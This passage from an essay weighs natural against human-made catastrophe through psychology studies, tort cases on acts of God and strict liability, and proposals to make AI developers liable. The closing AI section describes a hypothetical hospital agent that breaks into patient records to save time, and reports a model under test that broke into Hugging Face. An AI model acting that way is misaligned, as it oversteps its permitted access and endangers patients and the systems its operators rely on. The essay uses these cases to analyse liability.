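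Rudski and colleagues then looked for a feature that might explain the preference. People who found the human-made versions scarier, more dangerous or worse tended to prefer the natural ones more strongly. But the researchers estimated that someone who saw no difference on any of those three counts would still prefer the natural versions by 0.27 points on the five-point scale. People's views of which version was more unfair didn't predict the preference at all. This counts against the idea that the preference is about justice, although "unfair" can also mean unlucky. For example, 174 people called inheriting cancer more unfair than getting it from smoking, and three disagreed.

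A second group of 91 people rated how responsible the victim or a perpetrator was for each event, and which version caused more outrage. The human-made version caused more outrage in seven of the ten pairs. The preference for natural causes remained after the researchers adjusted for responsibility and outrage. This is weak evidence, because the calculation used only ten average scores, one for each pair, and the ratings of outrage came from different people than the preferences. With so few data points, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of blame.

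### Vaccines and diseases

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied a choice between a natural danger and a manufactured one in 1990. They found that people were reluctant to vaccinate an imaginary child if the vaccine could kill, even when it was much less likely to do so than the disease. If the disease would kill 10 children in 10,000 and the vaccine would kill 5, a parent who refuses the vaccine doubles the child's risk of death.

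Most psychologists would call this refusal to vaccinate omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from doing nothing. It could equally be a preference for natural risks over human-made ones, because the natural danger in this choice is also the one that follows from inaction. A choice in which acting leads to the natural danger would help separate the two explanations. For example, a family living beside a leaking factory could be offered a house in a valley where a wild disease carries half the risk. If parents refuse to move, they are avoiding harm through their own actions. If they move readily but still refuse vaccines, the disease's natural origin probably explains part of their refusal.

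*Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* cites earlier research that traces omission bias mainly to judgments of causation, because people think that somebody who acts causes the harm more than somebody who stands by. In the paper's own experimental setup, a computer highlighted one option, and an agent could either press a key to switch or leave it alone. The same harm followed either way. This design separates action from inaction without involving nature.

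Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. It would lead people to judge the company that switches on its machine more harshly than officials who leave a stoppable asteroid alone, even if the probability and the number of deaths were identical.

### Anger and willingness to pay

People who judge human-made harm to be worse than natural harm aren't necessarily willing to spend more on addressing it. *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation* describes two opposing effects. Outrage at the people who caused a problem can make others more eager to solve it, but those who don't feel responsible may refuse to contribute, especially when they can blame a negligent company. Similarly, research summarised in *Belief in a Just What?* found that people respond to disasters with more altruism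 and community support when they attribute them to nature rather than to other people.

A survey that measured concern by asking how much tax people would pay could therefore badly misjudge their concern about the machine. Suppose a woman would pay $50 a year to help deflect an asteroid but nothing to help make the company's machine safe. She might care less about the machine, or she might be furious and think the company should pay the full cost. Viscusi's method avoids some of this problem by having people choose which deaths to prevent.

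### Judgments about extinction

None of the harms discussed so far comes close to extinction, and the deadliest in Rudski's list kills 30 people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They adapted the comparison from Parfit to test whether people share his view that the difference between the second and third outcomes is a greater loss than the difference between the first and second. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater.

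The researchers varied the victims, the harm, and what they told participants about the future. In one version the victims were zebras. In another the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In a third the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and in the last they told participants that survivors would have a future without war, crime or depression.

| Version | British participants who thought the last step was worse | American participants who thought so |
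|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the share who agreed with Parfit, though the rise for sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. Among people who had made reducing existential risk their top cause, 86% agreed even in the basic version. Changing the description can more than triple the share who find extinction uniquely bad, so survey results about extinction depend heavily on wording.

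Schubert and colleagues did not vary the cause of the catastrophe. Parfit had written about a nuclear war, but they replaced it with "a catastrophe" because they saw no reason to specify what kind. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means some participants may have pictured an asteroid and others a war.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five newer studies, four in the United States and one in China, that also asked about extinction in general. Where the studies gave examples, they listed an asteroid impact alongside nuclear war, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic. About two-thirds of participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and roughly a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. The median American participant put the chance of it at 5%, but said the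 chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

The answers again depended on the question. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked it against seven everyday concerns, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues also asked how probable extinction would have to be for people to make preventing it the top priority. Asking first about a threat to a single city lowered the median answer from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how people actually prioritised extinction risk. If people don't base their priorities on probabilities even when asked to, it would be rash to infer from their answers exactly how they weigh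 risks from asteroids against risks from machines.

No published experiment on extinction seems to have varied only whether the cause was natural or human. Coleman and colleagues call for studies that compare extinction in general with extinction from a single, concrete cause. A project at the Oregon Research Institute on public views of global catastrophes covers asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as nuclear war and AI, so it could allow a comparison of natural and human causes. But unless the researchers keep the number of deaths and the probability the same for each catastrophe, people's answers may just reflect which one they think is more likely or more painful.

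### Bias or moral judgment

According to one of two rival explanations, people prefer natural causes because feelings distort their judgment. Rudski and colleagues, like Siegrist and Sütterlin, appeal to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something safe because it gives them a good feeling. Nature gives many people a good feeling, so they judge sunshine leniently and chemicals harshly. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* links these judgments to a cultural inheritance and proposes that people with a Romantic view of nature judge human-made hazards more severely and natural ones more leniently.

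The other explanation is that people are responding to things that often accompany human-made harm and do matter morally. Somebody may deserve blame, the victims may never have agreed to the risk, and someone who could have controlled the danger may have chosen not to. On this account, an oil spill seems worse than a natural disaster that kills as many birds because the company could and should have prevented the spill.

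Mistakes about the size of a risk don't explain the results of these experiments. People in the oil spill experiment knew how many birds had died and still judged the human-made case to be worse. Friedman, in a paper on divergent reactions to risk, notes that many scholars think people get the size of risks wrong through heuristics, biases and ignorance. Campaigners often assume the same, and expect voters to worry more about pandemics or less about terrorism once they know the facts.

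Siegrist and Sütterlin regard the result as a bias and warn that it could lead to riskier decisions, presumably because people might reject a safer technology for one that feels better. If a country closed a power station expected to cause one death a year and replaced it with a more natural-seeming source that caused three, two more people would die each year. That is a good argument against choosing energy sources by how they make people feel, but it doesn't show that the feelings behind the experiment were mistaken, because moral judgments often involve feeling. Most people feel angrier when they read about a murder than when they read about a fatal lightning strike, and their anger is a response to the murder being wrong. Both explanations predict that feeling accounts for the difference in the experiment.

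Some of Rudski's pairs do point to bias. A rash from poison ivy or formaldehyde has no obvious culprit, and neither does a sunburn from a tanning bed, yet the preference for natural causes was strongest for these two harms. If blame explained the preference, the gap should have been largest for the stabbing, which ranked only fifth. Participants in the second group also thought, by 61 to 3, that the tanning-bed victim had more choice than the beachgoer, so if people mainly wanted control over their risks, they should have preferred the tanning bed.

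So part of the preference is probably a liking for natural things as such. Hansson would call this the fallacy of naturalness, and it gives nobody a reason to fear a machine more than an asteroid. These researchers didn't vary consent or blame independently of origin, so it is unknown how much of the preference would remain without this liking. An experiment could tell different groups about the same number of deaths on an island, with the same probability beforehand, and vary consent or blame separately from origin.

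| What participants read | If they simply favour nature | If they respond to blame and consent |
|---|---|---|
| A meteorite that nobody could have stopped kills the islanders | Least bad | Least bad |
| A meteorite kills them because officials carelessly ignored a warning | No worse than the unstoppable meteorite | Worse |
| A machine kills them after its owners ignored their objections | Worse | Worse |
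| A machine kills them after every islander agreed to the risk and its builders took every precaution | Worse | About the same as the unstoppable meteorite |

Comparing responses to the careless officials and the agreed machine would help distinguish the two explanations. If participants still condemned the agreed machine, consent and blame could not be the reason. If they judged it like the unstoppable meteorite but judged the careless officials more harshly, they would be responding to how people behaved, and the hazard's origin would hardly matter to them. A mixed result is quite likely, and the sizes of the gaps would then show how much each explanation contributes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% of participants calling an event very bad, the researchers would need nearly 400 participants in each group, more than twice Rudski's whole main sample.

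An extinction version would need more careful wording. Coleman and colleagues found that most people imagine extinction as a catastrophe with great suffering, and think a painful extinction is worse than a painless one. The description would therefore have to specify how painful and how fast the extinction would be, as well as its probability, and say that no AI survives. An island of adults is the better place to start, because an extinction version would also have to explain how all eight billion people, including children, could have agreed to the machine.

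Even if studies clearly showed that people care about blame and consent, a philosophical dispute would remain. Consequentialists could explain this concern as a useful habit, since anger deters careless companies. Defenders of rights would reply that people are angry because the company wronged them, whether or not their anger deters anyone.

Surveys can't settle that argument, since a majority can be wrong about morality. They can still inform it, because philosophers on both sides test their theories against intuitions about cases, such as the sleeper in Smith's game of Russian roulette. If an intuition disappears once people learn that the chemical in the poison ivy was as harmful as the one in the bottle, a theory doesn't need to account for it. It is harder to dismiss an intuition that depends on whether anybody agreed to the danger and that people still have when they compare the cases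 side by side.

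## Acts of God and strict liability in the courts

Judges have had to decide real versions of the island cases, in which nature and people both contribute to a disaster and somebody has to bear the loss. English and American courts mostly rely on strict liability, which applies even to careful defendants, and the act of God defence, which can excuse them. The difficulty is deciding when to attribute a harm to nature.

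### Mines, lakes and a rat

The English rule of strict liability for escapes from land comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Two mill owners had a reservoir built over disused mine workings. When it filled, the water broke through the old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness, although their engineer and contractor had been careless. The House of Lords held the owners liable anyway (the speeches are reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*). The Lords adopted Mr Justice Blackburn's rule from the lower court that anyone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do damage if it escapes is liable for that damage, even if he was not careless. Blackburn allowed an excuse if the victim was at fault, or perhaps if an act of God caused the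 escape.

Lord Cranworth compared two earlier cases about water flowing from a higher mine into a lower one. In *Smith v Kenrick*, the upper owner dug out all his coal and left no barrier, so water seeped into the mine below. He owed nothing because the water had followed its natural course, and Cranworth attributed the flood to God. In *Baird v Williamson*, the upper owner pumped up extra water, which also ended up in the lower mine. Cranworth attributed this flood to the defendant, who had to pay even though he had worked carefully.

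The water was equally natural in both mines, so its origin can't explain the difference. The first owner had removed a barrier, and removing a barrier is the disputed case in Foot's account of doing and allowing harm. Cranworth treated the owner as merely letting the water flow, and stressed that he had a right to take his own coal.

Some early courts applied the act of God defence broadly. In *Carstairs v Taylor* (1871), the court counted it as an act of God when a rat gnawed through a wooden box that collected rainwater from a roof, and the leak damaged the ground-floor tenants' property.

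The leading case is *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), about a landowner with artificial ornamental lakes. The lakes had never caused damage until 18 June 1872, when extraordinary rain burst the dams and the water carried away the county bridges downstream. The Court of Appeal excused her because the jury had found that she wasn't negligent and couldn't reasonably have anticipated such a flood. Lord Justice Mellish added, in the passage quoted in E-Law Resources' *Nichols v Marsland*, that she might have been liable if the flood had been no greater than earlier ones that could be expected to recur.

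She had chosen to store water for decoration above other people's bridges, and the jury also found that she might have prevented the damage if she had foreseen the flood. Her excuse was therefore that she, like any reasonable person, had not foreseen it, not that the damage was unavoidable.

### How American courts narrowed the excuse

*Industrial accidents, natural disasters and 'act of God'* (Faure, Liu and Wibisana, 2015) discusses many American cases in which judges made the act-of-God defence much harder to use. The defendant generally has to prove that the event was grave, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it alone caused the harm.

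Bad weather is rarely severe enough to count as an act of God. In 1936 the California Supreme Court held that a rainstorm that may have set a local record did not excuse the defendant, because heavy rain was normal in the region. North Dakota's Supreme Court accepted the defense in 1971, for a rainfall more than twice the worst expected in a hundred years.

Judges also took a broad view of what people can foresee. Nebraska's Supreme Court held in 1907 that builders should expect extraordinary rain if it has fallen before, even at irregular intervals. That standard is demanding for anything meant to last, because a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in fifty years.

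What counts as foreseeable also changes with science, so an event once treated as an act of God can stop being one as people learn more about it. In 1888 a South Carolina court accepted an earthquake as an excuse, which the other side did not contest. By 1991 two commentators were arguing that better forecasting and cheap earthquake-resistant construction had made that excuse untenable.

The requirement that nature be the sole cause is probably the hardest to meet. A Kentucky court held in 1931 that if a person's act, neglect or failure to act played any part, "the whole occurrence is thereby humanized". Defendants who can't show how much of the damage nature caused usually have to pay for all of it. When Apex Oil blamed a flooded Mississippi for a barge accident that spilled oil, the court pointed out that the company knew about the dangerous current and had sent a tug too weak to handle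 it. The landowner in *Nichols* might well have lost under this test, because the water that destroyed the bridges came from her lakes.

### The Restatement and its critics

Not all American courts adopted *Rylands*. In 1873 a New York court heard a case about a paper mill's steam boiler that had exploded and flown through several of a neighbour's buildings. It held that a boiler's owner was liable for such damage only if someone proved negligence.

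Strict liability survived for a narrower class of activities. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the definition of an abnormally dangerous activity from the third Restatement, one of the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law. The activity must remain highly risky despite reasonable care and must not be in common use.

Under section 522 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable even if a force of nature that no one could have expected triggers the harm. According to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), the same applies if an animal or another person's carelessness triggers it, but the drafters took no position on a third person's deliberate act.

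The law school gives the example of a farmer who burns straw on his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires escape about 10% of the time. The wind picks up unexpectedly and the fire spreads to a neighbour's property. If burning straw counts as abnormally dangerous, the farmer is liable under section 522. The neighbour's loss is the kind of harm that made the fire dangerous, so the unexpected wind hardly affects the farmer's liability.

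Restatements do not bind courts, and a New Mexico appeals court rejected section 522 in *Trotter v. Callens* because it found no good reason to refuse the act-of-God defence. But the court limited the defence to natural events that would have caused the injury whatever the defendant had done. The wind would not have harmed the neighbour without the fire, so the farmer would probably have to pay under this rule too.

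### When liability can change the outcome

There is also an economic argument for the excuse, which Faure and colleagues set out. If the purpose of liability is to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them, the quantity to minimise is:

E(SC) = wx + p(x)A

Here E(SC) is the expected social cost, x is the amount of care, w is the cost per unit of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and A is the harm an accident would do. The best level of care, x*, is where one more unit of care costs as much as it saves in expected harm, or w = −p′(x*)A. If nature would cause the accident however careful the defendant was, p′(x) is zero. Making the defendant pay would then not lead anyone to take additional useful precautions.

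Suppose a burst dam would do $10 million of damage. A spillway makes an ordinary flood less likely to burst the dam, but an extraordinary flood, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, would burst it even with the spillway.

| Spillway | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of an ordinary burst | Total expected cost | Total including the extraordinary flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
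| Small | $20,000 | 1 in 500 | $40,000 | $41,000 |
| Large | $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $60,000 | $61,000 |

A reservoir owner who has to pay for the damage from ordinary bursts will build a small spillway, and she will build the same one if she also has to pay for the damage from extraordinary floods.

But she could also drain the lake. Suppose it is worth $40,500 a year to her, so that she will keep it if the law excuses her for the extraordinary flood and drain it if the law holds her liable. If the flood does damage only because the lake is there, draining it is the better outcome, since the lake costs more than it is worth. If the same rain would have destroyed the bridges anyway, liability would make her drain a harmless lake that she values. The economic argument therefore supports the excuse in *Trotter* better than the one in *Nichols*.

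The reason the owner failed to take care also matters. Liability can't make people guard against something they have never thought of, but it can encourage them to find out how large floods get. Very heavy liability, however, may drive people out of activities that mostly benefit others.

### Fukushima and the nuclear conventions

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) makes the operator of a reactor liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault, unless the damage results from an insurrection or "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami of up to 13 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose seawall could hold back 5.7 metres. The water flooded the emergency generators in the basement, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

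The government refused to exempt the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), from liability, although this disaster would seem to be grave and exceptional if any was. According to Saito, Layne and Sieg, the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, explained in parliament that disasters on that scale had happened before and the risk was known.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012) explains that ministers in 1961 described the exemption as covering a "super-act of God", beyond all imagination. The government took this to mean a disaster that humanity had never experienced, and compared the earthquake and the tsunami with the largest on record anywhere. The government's view did not bind the courts, but the operator would have had to prove to them that it was exempt.

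TEPCO may have been careless, but this reasoning did not depend on that. The plant's designer, General Electric, had reportedly known since the 1970s that the generators were vulnerable to flooding. But even an operator with a much better seawall would have been liable if a tsunami within human experience had overtopped it.

The tsunami and the nuclear accident had very different legal consequences. The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 16,000 people and left almost 3,000 missing, while the reactor accident, according to the agency, killed nobody. Yet victims of the reactor accident could claim compensation from a company with unlimited liability, and had received about 1,334 billion yen by late October 2012. Families who lost their homes to the tsunami had no such company to claim from, though the state may have owed them help.

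The refusal to exempt TEPCO made clear that the company was responsible, but in practice it did not bear the cost alone. Its required financial security covered only 120 billion yen, less than a tenth of that sum, and a body half-owned by the government bought a trillion yen of TEPCO's shares. If the company had been exempt, the statute would still have required the government to help the victims.

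Diplomats had argued over the same exemption in 1963, when they drafted the Vienna Convention on liability for nuclear damage. Delegates who wanted to delete it, including those of the United States, argued that whoever creates a risk should bear it and that operators can prevent damage better than the public can. Japan replied that it was especially exposed to natural disasters and that insurers usually refused to cover them. Others compared such disasters to wars, which operators don't control either. After two days of debate, the delegates kept the exemption but let each country remove it by law.

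The 1997 protocol to the convention removed the exemption for exceptional natural disasters for countries that joined the protocol, leaving only armed conflict, hostilities, civil war and insurrection as excuses of this kind. The official explanation was that operators are supposed to build nuclear plants to withstand even such disasters. Japan was not a party to the convention, so its exemption was still in force in 2011.

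### The mud volcano in Java

An Indonesian court reached the opposite result in a case with less clear facts. On 29 May 2006, hot mud burst out of a rice field in Sidoarjo, East Java, about 150 metres from a gas well that the company Lapindo Brantas was drilling. Two days earlier, an earthquake had struck Yogyakarta, about 280 kilometres away. The mud buried several villages, and by 2007 losses and expenses had passed 5 trillion rupiah (about $560 million).

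The environmental group Walhi sued Lapindo and the government. It argued that the drillers had left part of the well without a protective steel casing, and that they were strictly liable in any case. One technical expert blamed the drilling, while four experts for the defendants said the cause was natural. The court decided that the earthquake had caused the eruption and held nobody liable, and an appeals court agreed.

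Faure and colleagues object that the court treated nature and negligence as alternatives and stopped looking for a human cause once it had found a natural one. They think Lapindo would have failed the American tests. Larger and closer earthquakes had not set off an eruption there. Researchers compared the earthquake's pressure on the site to that of an adult's footstep, and the drilling's pressure to that of ten or twenty elephants. At least five other mud volcanoes lay nearby, so an eruption was foreseeable. Even a leading scientist who blamed the earthquake accepted that the drilling might have contributed.

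Other researchers disagreed, pointing out that the well seemed to be intact after the eruption. The dispute made the burden of proof very important. An American court would have required Lapindo to prove that the earthquake was the sole cause, which Lapindo probably couldn't have done with such divided evidence.

### Fletcher's theory of one-way risks

The American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, offered a moral explanation of many such rulings. He thought that people have no claim against each other for risks they impose mutually, as two ordinary motorists do when they put each other at about the same risk. A motorist who carries dynamite puts the others at far greater risk than they put him. Fletcher (1986) later summarised the theory in two principles. An injurer should be liable only for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, one the victim did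 not impose in return, and should not be liable if there was an excuse for imposing it.

In all the cases below, one side imposed most of the risk. The reservoir threatened the mine and the reactor threatened the people of Fukushima, but not the other way around. The theory's verdicts therefore depend mainly on whether the side that imposed the risk had an excuse. The table is based on the assumption that reasonable ignorance of the danger is an excuse.

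| Case or rule | Possible excuse | What the theory implies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rylands* | The owners knew of no danger, but their contractors should have | Liable | Liable |
| New York boiler | Only if nobody could have found the defect | Liable, without such an excuse | Liable only if negligent |
| *Nichols* | Nobody could have anticipated the flood | Not liable | Not liable |
| Section 522 | Nobody could have expected the natural event | Not liable | Liable |
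| Fukushima | None, since the risk was known | Liable | Liable |
| Java mudflow | None, in an area with mud volcanoes | Liable if the drilling contributed | Not liable |

The theory fits the English cases and Fukushima fairly well. The mudflow ruling doesn't refute it, since the court found that the drilling had not caused the harm. But the theory conflicts with the New York boiler case. It also conflicts with section 522, unless the excuse is much narrower than reasonable ignorance.

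It also does not easily explain a case from British India, where irrigation reservoirs burst after the heaviest rain in many years and washed away a railway. Legitquest's copy of the judgment shows that the local courts found for the landowner who kept the reservoirs. The Privy Council did the same, according to Court Kutchehry's *Lill Dhary Muhton Vs Ram Lall Singh and Others*, partly because storing water was necessary and allowed many cultivators to live off the land. The risk was one-way, since the railway did not endanger the reservoirs, but the Council gave more weight to who needed the water.

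Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* that fairness in this area is mainly about sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities. This view explains why the cultivators' needs were relevant, but not why the railway should have borne the whole loss while others got the water.

The Restatement's exception for activities in common use looks like a rough version of Fletcher's first principle, because if everyone does something, everyone endangers everyone else. But the risks of a common activity are not always mutual: people who live near a gas pipeline do not endanger the company that runs it. The economist Shavell (2024) criticises the exception for exempting hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas, however dangerous they are. He also found that the first Restatement's drafters appear to have invented the exception, which weakens any claim that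 it reflects long experience of what is fair. The exception may matter again in proposals to make AI developers strictly liable.

### From liability to morality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes tort law, the law of civil wrongs, as a way for victims to shift the costs of misfortune to others. A defendant may have to pay without having done anything blameworthy, as the mill owners in *Rylands* had to. The Indonesian court, by contrast, held that Lapindo and the government had a moral obligation to repair the damage and stop the mud but were not legally liable, and it thought they had already done enough.

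The rulings are still useful evidence about morality, because judges have to hear both sides, give reasons and deal with later cases that test those reasons. A natural trigger alone rarely excused an American defendant. The courts asked who had brought the danger there, what that person could have known, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. If a hazard's natural origin mattered in itself, it is hard to see why a landowner should be responsible for flooding from a rainstorm in one case and nobody should be in another.

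The rulings don't show which moral theory is correct. The delegates who opposed the exemption in 1963 argued that it was fair for operators to bear the risks they created, and that operators could best prevent the damage. A defender of rights could accept the first argument and a consequentialist the second, and both would support the same rule. Some rules also have causes with no moral significance. Japan's argument for the exemption relied on what insurers were willing to cover, and Faure and colleagues warn that industries with large sums at stake lobby over liability.

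These rules also apply only after damage has occurred. If the reservoir in *Rylands* had held, the mine owner would have had no claim under the rule for having lived with the danger. The Lords' ruling left the mill owners free to build another reservoir without the mine owner's permission, as long as they paid for any damage it did.

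## Strict liability for AI developers

The landowner in *Nichols v Marsland* paid nothing for the bridges destroyed when her lakes flooded, because nobody could have expected the storm. An AI developer might try a similar excuse. Suppose a company sells a hospital an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) to order supplies. The agent breaks into the patient records to save time, the records system crashes, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong drug. Nobody at the company told the agent to do this or expected it to, so the company could argue that the agent's behaviour was as unforeseeable as the storm.

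The comparison between the agent and the storm is weak because the storm came from outside the landowner's property, while the company trained the agent and chose to sell it. The agent is more like a tiger, whose keeper can't predict whom it will attack but is strictly liable under the common law when it does.

### Blaming the machine

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would apply to a hospital that used the system as well as to its developer.

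The rule doesn't make anybody liable, though. The patient's family would still need an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence, and the developer would have several arguments left.

| The developer's argument | Does section 1714.46 bar it? |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | Yes |
| A nurse had misread the label, so the patient would have received the wrong drug anyway | No, this concerns causation |
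| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would touch patient records | No, this concerns foreseeability |
| The hospital gave the agent a password it didn't need | No, this concerns the fault of others |

The landowner in *Nichols* won by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, and AI developers in California can still make that argument. It should get harder to make with each incident, just as earthquakes became a poorer excuse as science improved. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law professor Keith Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. A developer whose agents do the same next year will struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

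The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, wants to close this gap for the worst disasters. Its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would bar developers from arguing that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The drafters reason that every catastrophe a model causes results from decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it, so no AI disaster has a natural origin. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that those people were careless, which is why the drafters want strict liability.

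### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Judges could impose strict liability by treating the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, they would weigh six factors: how likely the activity is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

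The severity of the possible harm is the easiest factor to satisfy, since the heads of several AI companies have said the technology could destroy civilisation. Likelihood is harder to establish, because nobody has a figure for frontier models like the one for escaping straw fires. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of injury and property damage. The July break-in exposed little more than the answers to a test of hacking skill. An agent that shut down a power station would fit the doctrine much better than one that stole credit card numbers.

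On reasonable care, Porcaro compares AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected despite every precaution. He thinks safeguards on AI are bound to be imperfect because the models are complex, don't behave the same way every time and accept almost any input. Ramakrishnan agrees that they are imperfect, but thinks they give substantial protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with modest technical skill can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the published model. This factor therefore favours strict liability much more strongly for published models.

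Porcaro calls the July break-in a perfect example of why AI is ultrahazardous. But he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which makes the break-in a better example of ordinary carelessness. To show that care isn't enough, he would need a case in which the developer was careful.

Whether frontier AI is in common use depends on how one describes the activity. Many people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Similarly, many people burn natural gas but few companies transmit it, yet the common-use exception shields gas transmission from strict liability. A judge could extend that reasoning to AI. Fletcher's theory more clearly supports strict liability, because the public doesn't endanger the developers in return.

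Blasting is safer in a desert than in a city, but location hardly matters for an AI agent, which can reach a hospital's systems over the internet from anywhere. The nearest equivalent may be the difference between testing an agent on an isolated computer and on one with an internet connection.

The developers' best argument against strict liability is the value of their models, which Ramakrishnan describes as among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. But the Third Restatement's shorter definition leaves value out, so the result could depend on which version a state's judges follow. Judges would also be extending a doctrine about reservoirs and explosives to software, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Porcaro admits that a plaintiff would be far from certain to win.

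### A bill for catastrophes

Legislators could settle the question themselves. The Future of Life Institute's bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It applies to developers that have used more than about 10^26 arithmetical operations in a single training run, and only to catastrophic harm, defined as any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
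- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Separate deaths within a twelve-month period count together, so a developer whose models caused two deaths a week would reach the threshold of 100 within a year. If an accident killed 99 people, their families would have to rely on existing law and might need to prove negligence, whereas none of the families would need to prove it if 100 people had died.

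For models with published weights, the bill makes developers liable only for catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of release. It therefore reintroduces a foreseeability requirement for the models that developers are least able to control.

The bill exempts cloud providers, ordinary users and businesses that build on someone else's model, though other laws would still apply to them. The drafters say that these businesses can do little to test or safeguard the underlying model. Porcaro instead suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect full damages from either. This would make a user who recklessly deployed an agent liable, but it could also make a small business pay for a flaw that only the developer could have found.

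Porcaro argues for strict liability mainly on practical grounds. In a negligence case, judges and juries may have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Under strict liability, they don't have to decide that. He also expects large penalties to encourage better safeguards and to stop companies from leaving the public to pay for their accidents.

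### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because developers capture only some of the benefits of their models. Suppose a model that finds flaws in software would earn its developer $1 billion and save the companies that use it to fix their systems $10 billion, but would also help hackers do $3 billion of damage. Releasing it would make the world $8 billion better off. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $2 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay, so it could release the model.

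The argument is much weaker for extinction risks. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $8 trillion, more than 700 times all the benefits in this example. A court that knew the odds could find that release negligent too.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to address the worry about juries and technical evidence. If a model does something closely resembling a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The hospital agent's break-in would probably qualify. In a tougher version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. That would bring negligence close to strict liability, but a developer that proved this would still owe nothing.

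Ramakrishnan also wants courts to widen the duty of care. Negligence law mostly excludes purely financial or emotional injuries, so a customer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent might have no claim. But negligence law does cover some dangers that product liability would miss, such as a model that causes damage while its developer is still using it internally, or one that is stolen because the developer guarded it poorly.

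These arguments are mostly about preventing harm and preserving benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks fairness between injurer and victim is central to tort law, but that it plausibly matters far less than total harms and benefits when the risk is as large as a biological catastrophe. He also finds both the law and ordinary moral thought deeply divided over when fairness requires strict liability. A defender of rights would not decide the matter by total harms and benefits alone. But Ramakrishnan argues that even on a purely rights-based theory, a liability rule can be objectionable if it deprives other people of tools they need to protect themselves.

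### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule can compensate anyone after extinction, and both lose much of their deterrent effect at harms far smaller than that. The formula for the cost of accidents assumed that the defendant pays the full harm, A, but a company can't pay more than it owns. The table uses a hypothetical company worth $500 billion and values each life at $10 million.

| Deaths | Harm | Most the company could pay | Share of the harm |
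|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 50,000 | $500 billion | $500 billion | 100% |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | $500 billion | 5% |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | Nothing, with nobody left to pay or be paid | 0% |

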